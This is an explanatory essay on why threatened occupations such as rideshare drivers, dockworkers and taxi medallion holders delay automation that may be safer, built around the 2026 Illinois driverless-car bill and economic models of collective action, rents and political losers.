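# How threatened occupations delay automation that may be safer

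## What the conflict is about

Workers, including weavers, dockworkers, elevator operators and railway crews, have long resisted machines that could replace them. A few broke the machines, but most relied on licences, union contracts or laws that kept a person at the controls. When a machine may be safer than the people it replaces, a delay that protects their jobs also exposes everyone else to accidents the machine might have prevented. Driverless taxis and trucks have revived this problem, as has software that does part of a doctor's work.

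Illinois is debating whether to allow driverless cars. In February 2026 Kam Buckner, a Chicago Democrat, introduced a bill in the state House to test them, the *Autonomous Vehicle Pilot Project Act* (Illinois General Assembly, 2026). It would allow them in a few counties, including Chicago's, and let the state's transport department extend them statewide after three years if the trials showed they were safe. Drivers' unions oppose the bill. The Teamsters, campaigning against the Senate version, call the cars "untested and dangerous products" and want lawmakers to "kill" the act. On 17 November, as the legislature's autumn session opened, the robotaxi company Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent Alphabet, ran an advertisement on the political news site Capitol Fax, *It's time to bring safer rides to Illinois* (2026), claiming that its cars have 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries than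 human drivers. The day before, Shepherd (2026) reported in *Driverless Waymos still not a reality in Chicago* that the bill was in the House Rules Committee and that Waymo's cars in the city still had people at the wheel.

Both camps speak of safety, and both have money at stake.

### The terms

Rideshare drivers in Illinois are occupational losers: workers in one occupation who would lose jobs, pay or the value of a licence if a machine did their work. The term is neutral. The economic historian Joel Mokyr observes in *Innovation and Its Enemies* (1996) that changes in technique which leave nobody worse off are extremely rare, so almost any useful machine will produce some losers. Illinois has an estimated 100,000 rideshare drivers (Abou-Rizk, *Waymo begins testing in Chicago as bill seeks to legalize autonomous vehicles*, 2026). A motorcyclists' lobby and the state's trial lawyers also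 oppose the bill to legalize autonomous vehicles, but they are not occupational losers because they don't drive passengers for a living.

The losses and gains from such a change have different shapes. Concentrated losses and diffuse gains are what results when a change costs a few people a lot each and benefits many people a little each. Waymo's own safety figures give a sense of how thin a diffuse gain can be. They put crashes with a serious injury at 0.01 per million miles for its cars and 0.21 for human drivers on comparable streets. Taking those numbers at face value, a car that covers 10,000 miles a year would be in such a crash about once in 480 years with a human driver, and about once in 10,000 years with the machine. Hardly anyone would notice the improvement in their own life. Over the 271 million miles that Waymo's cars had driven without a driver by June 2026, it adds up, on the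 company's count, to 55 fewer serious crashes. A driver who loses the work, on the other hand, loses it this year and knows exactly why. (The gains are not all diffuse, of course. Waymo itself stands to gain a great deal.)

Economic rent is income above what a worker or owner would earn in an open market, and it often depends on a rule that limits entry. Acemoglu and Robinson (2019), in *Rents and Economic Development*, describe it as a return greater than an asset's next best alternative. They also recall the economist Gordon Tullock's point that rents tend to benefit only their first holders. If a city caps the number of taxi permits, buyers bid up the price of a permit until it reflects the protected income. The original holder keeps the gain, and the buyer then earns little more than an ordinary living. If the city later abolishes the cap, the buyer loses savings without ever having enjoyed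 much of a privilege. Later holders therefore resist reform strongly, and with some reason. Rideshare drivers hold no permit of this kind and probably stand to lose mostly ordinary pay. How badly that hurts depends on what other work they can find.

Blocking here means using political, legal or bargaining power to stop, delay or restrict a new technology, which is broader than its meaning in some of the economics literature. *Political Losers as a Barrier to Economic Development* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000), for example, models a monopolist who can only pay a cost to keep out a rival's better technology or let it in. Unions and licensed trades have mostly won outcomes between those two, such as delays and restrictions.

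Semi-automation covers equipment that a person still guides for part of the task, and full automation covers equipment that needs no person in normal operation. The boundary between them is not always clear. Waymo's chief safety officer told a Senate hearing that remote operators, some of them in the Philippines, give its cars guidance but do not drive them, as the Chicago broadcaster WTTW reported in *Illinois Legislator Looks to Pave Road for Potential Self-Driving Car Pilot Program* (2026). It seems reasonable to call such a car fully automated, though people still support it remotely.

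A human-presence rule is a law or contract clause requiring a person to be on board, at the controls or in charge even if a machine can do the task. In 2023, Illinois lawmakers considered a bill that would have barred autonomous vehicles from carrying goods or passengers without a human safety operator, according to the legislative tracker LegiPlex in *Illinois 2023-2024 Regular Session*. Buckner's bill would instead treat the automated system as the licensed driver while it is engaged.

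### Three questions in one argument

Public debate over cases like this one mixes three questions: whether the machine is safer, who bears the loss, and who has the power to delay the machine. Answering one does not settle the others.

Whether the machine is safer is a factual question, answered by comparing it with the accident or error rate of people doing the same task in the same conditions. The Teamsters' description "untested" is hard to defend after 271 million driverless miles. But those miles come from Phoenix, Los Angeles, the San Francisco Bay Area, Austin and Atlanta, none of which has a Chicago winter. Waymo responds that it has tested its systems over two winters in places such as Detroit and Buffalo, according to Abou-Rizk, who also notes federal investigations into its cars for illegally passing stopped school buses. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) add that the cars drive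 only on urban roads the company has already mapped, so the record does not cover the poorly marked roads of rural Illinois. The motorcyclists' lobbyist told WTTW that Waymo picks its numbers selectively. The company's figures show injury crashes with motorcycles down by 82%, so the lobbyist must be disputing the data itself. Better evidence could resolve all of these disagreements.

Crash data can't show who bears the loss from driverless cars or how large it is. Service Employees International Union Local 1 estimates that each driverless car replaces four drivers because it can run around the clock without breaks (Malevska, 2026, *Bill aims to study how self-driving vehicles can be integrated into public transit*). This is the union's own figure and may be too high. Waymo promises hundreds of full-time jobs, which is few compared with 100,000 drivers, though it is uncertain how many of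 those drivers the cars would displace, or how soon. The drivers lose just as much if the cars are excellent as if they are mediocre, and very safe cars would, if anything, displace them sooner. The size of the drivers' loss is also no evidence that the cars are dangerous.

A loss does not delay automation by itself. Acemoglu and Robinson even argue that economic losers without political power cannot impede technological progress. In one small example, the service employees' union in Illinois helped to push through a law in spring 2026 that allows rideshare drivers to form a union, and by August they had one. Robotaxis threatened the drivers' income as much in July as in September, but by September the drivers had an organisation to speak for them. In October the Illinois Secretary of State, Alexi Giannoulias, who is running for mayor of Chicago, raised worries about labour and road safety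 while accepting the service employees' union's endorsement, as Miller reported in *Buckner on Giannoulias' self-driving car concerns* (2026). The bill would also take power from cities by forbidding them to regulate the cars (preemption, in which a higher level of government overrides the rules of a lower one), so Chicago's council would have no say.

Why do people confuse the three so easily? Mokyr offers a formal account that explains a good deal of it. Every society needs some rule for turning the preferences of its members into a yes or a no on a new technique, and in practice the rule is a mixture:

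G = αG_M + βG_D + (1 − α − β)G_V

Here G_M is the decision the market makes, with firms adopting whatever is profitable. G_D is the decision of an authorised few, such as a parliament, a court or a panel of experts, and G_V is the result of a popular vote. The weights α and β represent how much of the decision is left to the market and to the authorised few. People who expect to lose if the market decides will try to move the decision elsewhere, for instance to a licensing agency. Mokyr argues that uncertainty about public health and safety almost always reduces α, the market's weight.

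If this is right, a threatened occupation has a strong reason to argue about safety even when its real grievance is pay, because doubts about safety move the decision to a forum where the occupation has some influence. Those doubts may still be correct. Waymo has the same incentive to talk about safety, since it needs legislators to change the law. Motive is a poor guide to the facts here, so the crash record has to be judged separately.

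Medicine offers an example of how precaution and professional influence can be separated in principle. *When Better Artificial Intelligence Widens the Adoption Gap in Health Care* (2026) models why medical professionals might resist AI that works without their review. One term in the model represents the precautionary value of human review, since the AI may, for example, perform worse at some hospitals than at others. The reviews that professional influence secures are added on top. In the model, financial incentives alone can also change opposition. If hospitals keep the savings from AI and only the professionals organise, opposition starts earlier, because the professionals lose their review income and get none of the savings. These results come from a model, not from observing real hospitals, and in practice it is rarely obvious which reviews are precautionary and which result from influence.

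### Stopping, delaying and changing the terms

Resistance to a technology can keep it out for good, delay it, or change the terms on which it arrives, such as how fast it is introduced, how many workers are kept on, and what share of the gain goes to them. Most of the historical cases are delays or changes of terms, although popular accounts tend to describe all resistance as an attempt to stop the technology. Some people have tried to stop one, but Acemoglu and Robinson find relatively few instances in which economic losers blocked a major change, and they point out that even the Luddites, the English textile workers who smashed machinery, failed in the end.

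The Illinois unions want different things. The Teamsters want the bill defeated. A representative of the Machinists' union told WTTW that legislation should come only after studies of the cars' effects, which would mean a delay. The same representative told Abou-Rizk that automation is going to happen and that labour wants "a seat at the table". The service employees' union has proposed allowing one driverless car onto the road for each driver who leaves the Uber or Lyft app. The union estimates that such a car does the work of four drivers, so the rule would slow the change but still leave the remaining drivers with less work unless cheaper rides brought in new passengers.

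Demands over the pace and conditions of automation seem typical of current politics, and demands for compensation surprisingly rare. Chueri and Törnberg (2026), in *Meeting the Coming Wave*, searched about 1.5 million speeches given in 33 national parliaments between 2023 and 2026 for what politicians proposed to do about AI and work. Promoting and investing in the technology made up 55.2% of the responses, regulating or restricting it 21.8%, training 20.6%, and compensating those who lose 2.3%. These proposals may not become law, and speeches on AI and work were under one percent of the total even in 2026. But if politicians seldom offer to pay for a loss, it is not surprising that the people facing one focus on the speed and terms of the change.

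The categories can overlap. A rule that every robotaxi must carry a safety operator looks like a change of terms, since the cars remain legal, but it comes close to a ban because it removes the saving that made them worth running. Delay does not always come from opponents. Buckner's trial, limited to certain counties for three years, is itself a delay, and the sponsor defends it by saying that Illinois should not "take everybody else's word for it". When a machine's safety is in real doubt, a delay gives time to learn more. Mokyr (1997), in *The Political Economy of Technological Change*, gives an example of haste doing harm: the frantic rate of new designs in the American aircraft industry after the First World War probably held back a standard, mass-produced plane that would have made flying cheaper.

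### Three levers

Occupations have mostly used three ways to get a delay or better terms. One is the licence. New York and other cities capped the number of taxis, and the transferable permit, called a medallion, became a valuable asset. Another is the union contract. Dockworkers on the American East and Gulf coasts have bargained for clauses that keep fully automated equipment out of their ports but allow some semi-automated equipment. The third is a law or rule that requires a person. Elevator operators pressed for rules that kept an attendant in cars that passengers could already run by pushing a button. Seafarers benefit from cabotage laws, which reserve transport between a country's own ports for domestic carriers, often with domestic crews. American railway unions kept a fireman in the cab of diesel locomotives, which have no fire to tend.

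Taxi caps and cabotage laws mainly kept out human competitors, such as drivers of cheaper cabs and crews of foreign ships, rather than machines. They are included here because they show how an occupation gets and keeps a protective rule, and because the same rules can later hinder automation.

When an occupation resisted change, the public did not always lose a safer service. Railways objected to keeping firemen on diesel locomotives because they were paying for work that no longer existed, which is an argument about cost. Port operators also argue mainly from cost and speed, although automation leaves fewer workers in the yard who could be injured. Being foreign does not make a ship safer. Backers of robotaxis, by contrast, argue mainly from safety.

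## Why a few losers can outweigh many gainers

Far more people in a city would gain from driverless taxis than would lose, but councils and legislatures do not decide by counting the two groups. Occupations far smaller than Illinois's 100,000 rideshare drivers have delayed new machines for years. Economists have several explanations, which differ on who will fight automation and what would persuade them to stop.

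### Free riding and union dues

The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that rational, self-interested people in a large group will not act together to advance a shared interest, even if they all agree on the goal, unless somebody compels them or offers each of them a separate reward. People in a small group may act without either. Olson was attacking the common assumption that groups pursue shared interests much as individuals pursue private ones.

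Olson's argument depends on collective goods, which are benefits that nobody can feasibly withhold from some members of a group once others have them. A law against driverless taxis is a collective good for a city's drivers because it protects those who never lobbied for it as fully as those who did. Each driver does best if the others do the lobbying, which economists call free riding. Olson saw the same problem among competing producers. They would all earn more if they all cut output and the price rose, but no single producer can move the price, so each keeps producing and the price falls.

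Olson argued that a driver in a large group need not fear that refusing to contribute would lead others to refuse, because nobody would notice one missing contribution. He also didn't think that loyalty or ideology would usually persuade people to contribute. States can appeal to patriotism and a common culture, and everyone depends on the law and order they provide, yet no major modern state has been able to fund itself through voluntary contributions.

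In a made-up example, a city has 10,000 drivers and 5 million residents. Driverless cars would cost each driver $20,000 a year, or $200 million in total, and would bring each resident $60 a year in cheaper and safer travel, or $300 million in total. The city would gain $100 million a year overall. Taking part in the political fight costs each person $100 a year in money and time.

Residents would lose money by campaigning for the cars. Even a resident whose $100 secured them alone would gain only $60, and all 5 million together would spend $500 million to gain $300 million. A driver has $20,000 at stake against the same $100. But suppose that a campaign by all 10,000 drivers, costing $1 million, would raise the chance of a ban by 50 percentage points, and that each contribution adds an equal share. One driver's $100 then raises the chance by 0.005 of a percentage point, which is worth $1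 to that driver, so a selfish driver keeps the $100. If all of them do, there is no campaign, and each loses an income that cooperation might have saved.

So the drivers' advantage depends on a union collecting dues as well as on the large loss each driver faces, because 10,000 people are already a large group in Olson's sense. If every driver has to pay $100, each one gets a 50-point better chance of keeping $20,000, which is worth $10,000. The dues would be worth paying if the campaign improved the chance of a ban by anything more than half a point. The residents could match the drivers' $1 million with 20 cents each, but somebody would have to collect it from 5 million people, and no organisation can compel them to pay as a union can by controlling access to a job.

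Compulsion is therefore central to Olson's account of unions. The earliest unions were small and local, in trades such as printing and shoemaking, where a few workers could organise without compulsion. Once established, many unions made membership a condition of work. New York's carters, forerunners of the Teamsters, apparently had a closed shop (a workplace that takes only union members) as early as 1667. Workers seem to have wanted the compulsion. After the Taft-Hartley Act of 1947 required American unions to win a secret ballot before making membership compulsory, unions won 97% of the ballots over four years. Yet in one set of local unions, often fewer than 5% of members turned up to meetings. Olson thought this was consistent, because each worker wanted everybody to take part but preferred not to do so personally.

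Political influence then follows as a by-product. A union collects dues because it bargains with employers, and it can spend some of the money on lobbying. According to Olson, the American Medical Association's lobbying depended on a membership that it kept partly by helping members defend against malpractice suits and by publishing a journal they needed.

This may explain why rideshare drivers in Illinois, who had no common workplace and nobody to collect dues, had so little influence before they formed a union in 2026. Only about 14% of American transport workers belong to a union, according to the business commentators at Prof G Media, though that is more than double the private-sector rate.

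About half of the American states now forbid contracts that require workers to pay union dues. Olson expected such laws to kill trade unions if workers were as self-interested as the laws' supporters assumed. Unions in those states are generally weaker but have survived, and hotel workers in Las Vegas maintain a large one. Solidarity, or pressure from colleagues, evidently matters more than Olson allowed. That makes it somewhat easier for an occupation to organise, particularly one whose members meet every day on a dock or in a depot. It probably helps scattered residents much less.

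Sometimes a company lobbies for the same thing residents want. Olson treated a single large firm with its own stake in a law as a group of one, which has no free-rider problem because nobody else will do its lobbying. A robotaxi company fits this description, and Waymo's advertisement to Illinois legislators is the kind of spending he would expect. Unlike the company, its passengers would rather have several companies competing for their fares, but both want the cars on the road.

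Voting can also help the many who gain, because it takes so little effort that people do it without weighing the effect of one vote. Olson illustrates this with Samuel Johnson's remark that most English people would vote to restore the exiled royal family but would not give twenty shillings to bring it about. In a referendum on driverless taxis alone, the 5 million residents who each gain a little might well win. But in an ordinary election they choose between candidates who differ on schools, taxes and policing, and a gain of $60 a year is unlikely to decide many votes.

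Olson later extended the argument from single laws to whole economies. Marginal Revolution's *The Rise and Decline and Rise Again of Mancur Olson* (2021) lists the propositions of that work, including that organised groups seeking a larger share for their members slow the adoption of new technology. They do this partly through deliberate resistance and partly because they decide slowly and have to bargain with one another. If so, a machine may arrive years late even though nobody set out to stop it.

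### Lives saved without names

Safety gains attract less political support than lower fares because passengers can see when they pay less, but hardly anyone who benefits from a safety gain ever finds out.

Suppose that the whole $60 in the invented city came from safety. If a life saved is worth $12 million, roughly the figure American transport regulators use, then $300 million a year is equivalent to 25 lives saved. Those 25 people gain far more than any driver loses. A resident who knew that a human driver would otherwise kill him in June would give up nearly everything he owned to get the machines onto the road. But nobody knows who the 25 are, even afterwards, and each of the 5 million residents has only a one in 200,000 chance of being among them, so no group forms to push for the machines.

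The people a machine harms can be identified. Fernandez and Rodrik's *Resistance to Reform* (1991) credits the economist Anne Krueger with the term "identity bias" for the public's greater sympathy for losers it can identify, and connects it with Thomas Schelling's distinction between a known individual and a statistic. A displaced driver can testify before a committee, and so can the family of someone struck by a driverless car, but the family of someone the car did not strike has no reason to come. Even legislators who listen carefully to every witness will therefore hear mostly about the harms.

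If a human taxi driver kills a pedestrian, local newspapers may report the death, but few readers will connect it to the delay in allowing driverless taxis. Deaths under the existing arrangement are familiar, and no official signed an order that caused them. An official who approves a driverless taxi that later kills someone has signed the approval, so it is understandable that officials would prefer to wait.

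### Bootleggers and Baptists

An occupation that wants to keep a machine out does better with allies who have nothing to gain financially. The economist Bruce Yandle's 1983 essay *Bootleggers and Baptists* gave this kind of alliance its usual name. In parts of the United States, Baptists campaigned for laws that closed bars and liquor shops on Sundays because they thought drinking was wrong. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, favoured the same laws for removing their legal competition for a day. Legislators could vote for the laws on the Baptists' moral grounds and also please the bootleggers.

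Yandle had worked as a government economist, reviewing proposed regulations that seemed to him needlessly expensive. He expected the affected industries to oppose them, but some were afraid he would succeed in getting rid of them. He concluded that industry and labour wanted protection from competition, technological change and losses that threatened profits and jobs, and that a well-drafted safety or environmental rule could provide it. Regulators also had reasons to go along, since a simple uniform rule is easy to enforce and leaves little room for embarrassing mistakes. A law requiring every lorry to carry a driver is easy to enforce because any police officer can check it by looking through the window.

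In *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999), Yandle argued that lasting regulation of this sort needs both partners, because money without a moral case looks like a bribe and moral campaigners without money tend to run out of energy. He added that bootleggers care chiefly about the details of a rule, since they want it to limit legal sales but not drinking. His best example is the American Clean Air Act as amended in 1977, which required new coal-fired power stations to install exhaust-cleaning scrubbers even if they burned low-sulphur coal. Most environmental groups welcomed the requirement, as did producers of high-sulphur coal in the eastern states, whose customers could otherwise have switched to cleaner coal from the west.

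His other cases are closer to automation. He observed that companies with approved insecticides benefit when environmental groups oppose changes that would allow new and sometimes less risky substitutes. Established drug companies benefit when consumer groups defend a slow approval process. In both cases, people who sincerely care about safety can end up keeping a safer product off the market.

The attention to detail suggests a rough test for laws about driverless vehicles. Someone who cares only about safety should be content with a performance standard, under which any vehicle may operate if it has fewer accidents than the human benchmark. An occupation that cares about jobs needs a human-presence rule, because a performance standard protects nobody once the machine passes it. An advocate who insists on a person however good the machine becomes probably has some reason besides accidents.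 (The reason may be respectable. Passengers may want someone on board to help them in an emergency, for example.)

Calling a union a bootlegger can be unfair. A lorry driver who opposes driverless lorries may fear for both his job and his safety on the motorway, and he may know more about motorway safety than most legislators do. Companies can be bootleggers too. When a robotaxi company quotes road deaths to legislators, the people who campaign against those deaths serve as its Baptists.

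A weakness of the theory is that it fits too easily. Yandle remarked that once someone has explained the idea, bootleggers and Baptists seem to turn up everywhere, and most laws do satisfy some people's moral views while benefiting others financially. His evidence consists of cases he chose to illustrate the pattern. *Bootleggers & Baptists* (2018), a later review of regulations, found the alliance under several American administrations, but the kind of moral argument that wins can change dramatically from one to the next. If so, an occupation may have to change its argument when the government changes, even though its interest stays the same.

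### Why not let the machine in and tax it?

None of this explains why a powerful occupation would stop a machine instead of taking a share of the gains. In the invented city, a levy of $50 a year on each resident would raise $250 million. That would pay every driver $25,000, more than the $20,000 each had lost, and still leave every resident $10 better off. Drivers strong enough to win a ban should also be able to win the levy, which would leave them better off than the ban would.

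In 2000, Acemoglu and Robinson objected to the idea that economic losers block progress. They argued that losers without political power cannot block a new technology, and that losers who are sure of keeping their power have no reason to, since they can allow the technology and tax it. They concluded that the people who block it are "political losers", who have power now and expect to lose it because of the technology.

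Their model has a monopolist who also controls the state. It makes a manufactured good by an old method, and a rival has a better one. The monopolist can pay to keep the rival out, or let the rival take over the market and tax its sales. A monopolist that stays in power can also tax the citizens directly. Letting the rival in may cost it control of the state, however, and a monopolist that has let the rival in and then lost power gets nothing. It blocks if

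(q − s)T + Π(π₀) − sT* > C

where

- q is the chance that the monopolist keeps power if it blocks the new technology;
- s is the chance that it keeps power if it lets the technology in, and is no higher than q;
- T is what it can collect from the citizens by holding power;
- π₀ is the productivity of its own method, and Π(π₀) the profit it makes with that method;
- T* is the most it can raise by taxing the rival's sales, which depends on π₁, the productivity of the better method;
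- C is the cost of blocking.

On the left-hand side, (q − s)T is the income from power that the monopolist expects to lose by letting the rival in, and Π(π₀) is the profit it would give up. The monopolist gains by blocking the rival if these losses, minus the tax sT* it could expect to raise from the rival, exceed C.

Profit and tax revenue also depend on α, a number between 0 and 1 that fixes how sharply buyers respond to price:

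Π(π₀) = (1 − α)(απ₀)^(α/(1−α))

T* = (1 − α)(α²π₁)^(α/(1−α))

Suppose α = 1/2, so a 1% rise in price cuts sales by about 2%, and π₀ = 1 and π₁ = 4, so the new method is four times as productive. With the old method, the monopolist charges 2 per unit and sells a quarter of a unit, for a profit of 0.25. If it instead lets the rival in and taxes the rival's sales revenue at 50%, the rate that raises the most, the rival charges 1 and sells a whole unit. The price halves, and the monopolist collects 0.5 in tax, twice its old profit.

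If the monopolist is certain of keeping power whatever it does, then q = s = 1. The left-hand side is 0 + 0.25 − 0.5 = −0.25, and since blocking cannot cost less than nothing, it never blocks. Now suppose it is certain to keep power if it blocks but has only a 40% chance if it lets the rival in, so q = 1 and s = 0.4, and let T = 0.5. The left-hand side becomes 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.25 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.35. The monopolist will pay up to 0.35 to keep the better method out, even though the method is no worse than before. With the same q and T, and if blocking costs nothing, it blocks whenever its chance of keeping power after letting the rival in is below 75%.

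The model also implies more resistance to modest improvements than to large ones. The tax raises more than the old profit only if απ₁ > π₀, which here means that the new method must be more than twice as productive. If π₁ were 1.5, the tax would raise only about 0.19, against a profit of 0.25, and even a perfectly secure monopolist would block the new method if it could do so cheaply.

Acemoglu and Robinson use the fear of losing political power to explain why some elites in nineteenth-century Europe opposed industrialisation and others did not. Landowners in Britain and Germany lost economically from industrialisation but expected to keep their political position, and they did not try to stop it. Rulers and landowners in Russia and Austria-Hungary feared losing their political position, and they opposed railways. In 1850 Britain had 9,797 km of track, and the Russian empire had 501 km. Acemoglu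 and Robinson call their explanation of the difference speculative, and four countries are too few to prove much.

Two years later, Acemoglu and Robinson extended this argument in *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective* (2002). In their model, firmly entrenched rulers allow innovation because it does not threaten them, and rulers facing strong competition allow it because they would probably lose power if they blocked it. Rulers between these extremes block it because they have power to lose and cannot be sure of keeping it. Nobody can credibly promise to compensate them for losing power, because once they lose it they cannot enforce the promise.

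### Is a union a political loser?

The most obvious difference between a union and the monopolist in the model is that a union does not control the state. It cannot set taxes, and it needs legislators or an employer to act on its behalf. In his *Nobel Lecture* (2025), Acemoglu distinguishes the power that political institutions formally grant from the power that groups have in practice because they are organised or can sway legislators. Unions have the practical kind, so the model can still apply to them, with C as the cost of lobbying and strikes and T as what they gain from influence, such as better pensions or a say over other laws.

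The chances q and s carry over surprisingly well, because a union's strength depends directly on the jobs it represents. When a machine takes a member's job, the union loses that member's dues and vote, as well as a potential striker. Prof G Media argues that if the Teamsters, who have 1.3 million members, lose members to automation, they will lose income and with it political influence. Landowners who had lost their rents could still sit in the House of Lords, but an elevator operators' union has no power left once there are no elevator operators.

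Seen this way, the levy in the invented city looks less attractive. Drivers who accept it can no longer strike, since nobody needs them to drive, and they must trust the council to keep paying $25,000 a year to people who no longer work in the trade. If a ban were certain and free, the levy would be the better choice only if drivers thought it had more than an 80% chance of lasting, and many would reasonably doubt that.

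In other ways the model fits badly. It relies heavily on the monopolist's power to tax, and if a union has no way to share in the gains, the term sT* disappears. A union that accepts automation then loses Π(π₀), its members' protected pay, and gets nothing in return. It will block whenever that pay is worth more than the cost of the fight, even if its political influence is safe, because it is an economic loser protecting its income. Acemoglu and Robinson think a group strong enough to block could usually win some redistribution as well. Perhaps it could, but stopping a bill in committee is easier than persuading a legislature to levy a tax and give the proceeds to one trade.

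Unions can also enforce a contract in court, which the aristocracies could not. An employer can pay into a fund before the first machine arrives, or sign a job guarantee that workers can sue over. Deals that share the gains this way make the promise of compensation more credible, which weakens the motive to block automation.

Another difference is that the model's monopolist is a single actor, whereas a union has members, some of them close to retirement, and officials whose own jobs depend on the membership. Even if a payment fully compensated every driver, the union would still lose its members. Older drivers might gladly take the money while the leadership urged them to refuse. The officials may sincerely believe that the next generation of workers will fare worse without a union. Full compensation for the workers might therefore not end the opposition, which would be hard to explain if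 only pay were at stake.

The Teamsters also represent warehouse workers, so the union could survive the loss of some driving jobs, at least for a while, but a craft union with a single occupation could not. In the model, s is much closer to q for the broad union, which should therefore be more willing to bargain. Blocking may also fail to protect a union if non-union companies or rival cities adopt the machine and take the business anyway. Then q falls towards s, and the union has little to gain from holding out.

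### Not knowing who will lose

So far we have assumed that every driver knows exactly what they would lose to the machine. In practice, some would find better work and others would not, and few could predict which group they would be in. Fernandez and Rodrik showed that this kind of uncertainty alone can defeat a change that most people would end up liking.

Their example concerns trade reform, but it works for any change of this sort. Of 100 voters, 40 work in a sector that will certainly gain from the reform, and 60 work in a sector that will shrink. Of those 60, 20 will move and gain, and 40 will lose. Every gain and every loss is 0.2 units of income. If everybody knew their own fate, 60 people would vote for the reform and 40 against. But if the 60 know these totals and not which of them will gain, each has a one in three chance of gaining 0.2 and a two in three chance of losing 0.2,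 so each expects to lose about 0.067. All 60 then vote against the reform, even if none of them is risk-averse or confused. It fails, although it would have raised total income and left a majority better off.

Uncertainty can also let through a reform that most people later regret. Fernandez and Rodrik gave an example of this, but pointed out an asymmetry. Once a reform is in force, people learn how it affects them, and a disappointed majority can repeal it. If voters reject it at the outset, they learn nothing and will reject it again for the same reason, so mistaken rejections tend to last. Fernandez and Rodrik thought this might explain why businesses in South Korea, Chile and Turkey had been unenthusiastic about trade reforms that they later defended. Promises to compensate the losers do not easily solve the problem, because the winners, once they know they have won, may vote to stop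 paying.

In *Resistance to reform* (1998), Ciccone used the same trade model to argue that uncertainty can help a reform pass and last. Workers move into the activities that benefit from the reform and then vote to keep it, even if they would have opposed it had they known the outcome from the start. The bias towards existing arrangements is therefore weaker than it first appeared, and may depend on how easily people can change jobs.

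This uncertainty probably matters less for taxi drivers than it does in the trade example, because most of them can guess that driverless cars are bad news for them. It may matter more for people around them, such as mechanics, delivery workers or taxi dispatchers, who cannot tell whether they will gain or lose. Some who would eventually gain may join the opposition, so it could outnumber the actual losers.

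A trial is one way to break the deadlock, because it produces information that a refusal would not. Buckner's bill would produce information about safety, but less about what would happen to drivers, because a few hundred cars in a few counties would displace too few of them to show the rest what to expect. An experiment large enough to show that would already have put many drivers out of work.

### What to look for in the cases

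In all these accounts, the outcome depends on more than the number of people on each side, but the accounts make different predictions. If Olson is right, organisation should matter more than the size of the loss. An occupation with a strong union or a licensing body should win delays, while scattered workers with equally large losses should put up little resistance and lose. Resistance should also end once the losers have received as much money as the machine cost them.

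If Yandle is right, a protective rule should last as long as the occupation has a credible ally who cares about safety. When the ally concludes that the machine is safe and stops supporting the rule, the rule should become vulnerable, even though the workers need it as much as ever. A rule that survived for decades after everyone had stopped believing in its safety purpose would be evidence against his view.

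Fernandez and Rodrik would expect opposition to include people who would not actually lose before a machine arrives, and to shrink afterwards as those people discover that they have not lost. They would also expect places that refuse the machine to keep refusing until they get new information, perhaps from a neighbouring city.

The sharpest disagreement is between Olson on one side and Acemoglu and Robinson on the other, over how a single-occupation union should respond to a generous offer for its members' jobs. By Olson's reasoning, the members should accept if the offer covers their losses. By Acemoglu and Robinson's, the union should refuse even a large sum unless the deal also preserves the union itself, for example through a guaranteed number of jobs or a continuing payment for each machine.

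## Licences and capped permits: the taxi medallion

A union has to defend its protection each time a contract expires, but a licensed trade's protection is written into law. Licences can protect a trade through an entry standard or a cap. An entry standard admits anyone who meets a requirement such as passing an exam, finishing a course or showing a clean record. A cap fixes the number of permits, so even a qualified newcomer must buy one from a holder or wait for the authorities to issue more. New York's yellow taxis are subject to both, since the driver needs a licence from the city's Taxi and Limousine Commission and the car needs a medallion, which is the capped permit.

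The taxi trade can defend a licensing exam on safety grounds, because the exam might keep bad drivers off the road. A cap on permits does not make anyone drive better, although it may make the streets less crowded.

### Do entry standards raise quality?

About a quarter of American workers now need a licence, up from about 5% in the 1950s, according to Brookings' *Occupational Licensing and the American Worker*. The evidence that licensing improves their work is thin. Researchers often compare prices and some measure of the quality of the work, as Conversable Economist's *Occupational Licensing and Its Discontents* (2015) explains. In July 2015 the Treasury, the Council of Economic Advisers and the Department of Labor issued a joint review, usually called the White House report. Stricter licensing did not improve quality in 10 of the 12 studies they reviewed, according to Brown's *Occupational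 Licensing Hurts Just About Everyone, Says White House* (2015). The R Street Institute's *New White House report gives states a license to deregulate* cites price increases of 3% to 16% and a fall in the number of people practising.

Ten null results do not prove that licences do nothing, because quality is hard to measure and a licence might prevent rare disasters that few data sets would record. Still, a trade that asks for protection on safety grounds ought to have better evidence. The Mackinac Center quotes Morris Kleiner, the University of Minnesota economist whose work dominates the field, as concluding that licensing imposes net costs on society and does little for quality, health or safety.

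Kleiner's later work is more favourable to licensing on quality but less favourable on its effects on workers. *A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States* (Kleiner and Soltas, 2023) compares states that license an occupation with states that do not, and finds that licensing raises wages and hours but reduces employment. Customers seem to value the licensed service more, which offsets 80% of the rise in price. If a licence adds $10 to a bill, customers think the service is worth about $8 more. Higher wages repay workers for only 60% of the cost of the required training, including fees and lost earnings. Kleiner and Soltas put the average loss at 12% of the occupational surplus, the total benefit that workers and customers get from the occupation, and estimate that workers bear 70% of that loss.

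This is an odd result if trades seek licences to raise their own pay. The people who campaign for a licence probably already work in the trade and often escape the new training requirement, while later entrants have to pay for it. Tullock's point about the first holders of a rent would then apply to exams as well as permits. Customers' willingness to pay is an imperfect guide to safety, since they may just trust a certificate. According to the Minneapolis Fed's *The Negative Value of a Job License*, Kleiner and Soltas warn that their method reveals little about occupations that every state licenses, such as medicine.

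### How a $10 plate became an asset

During the Depression, some 30,000 drivers were competing for work in New York, and there were sometimes more cabs than passengers on the streets. The Haas Act of 1937 limited the number of taxis by restricting permits to existing cabs. The city sold each permit for $10 as a medallion, a tin plate that the owner bolted to the bonnet. Many permits lapsed, leaving about 12,000, and the city issued no new ones for almost 60 years. Much of what follows comes from Rosenthal (2019), a New York Times investigation based on 450 interviews and a database of every medallion sale since 1995.

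For about the first ten years nobody would pay for a medallion, because a capped permit has no value until more people want to run taxis than the cap allows. Once demand exceeded the cap, holders could sell their permits, and buyers had to work out what one was worth.

Let R be what an owner earns in a year above what the same person could earn by driving somebody else's cab (an economic rent), r the interest rate, and g the rate at which buyers expect R to grow. The most a buyer should pay is then

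P = R / (r − g)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that R is $40,000 and the interest rate is 8%. If buyers expect no growth, a medallion is worth $500,000, because that sum in the bank would earn the same $40,000. If they expect growth of 4% a year, it is worth $1 million. The cab carries the same passengers at the same fares in both cases.

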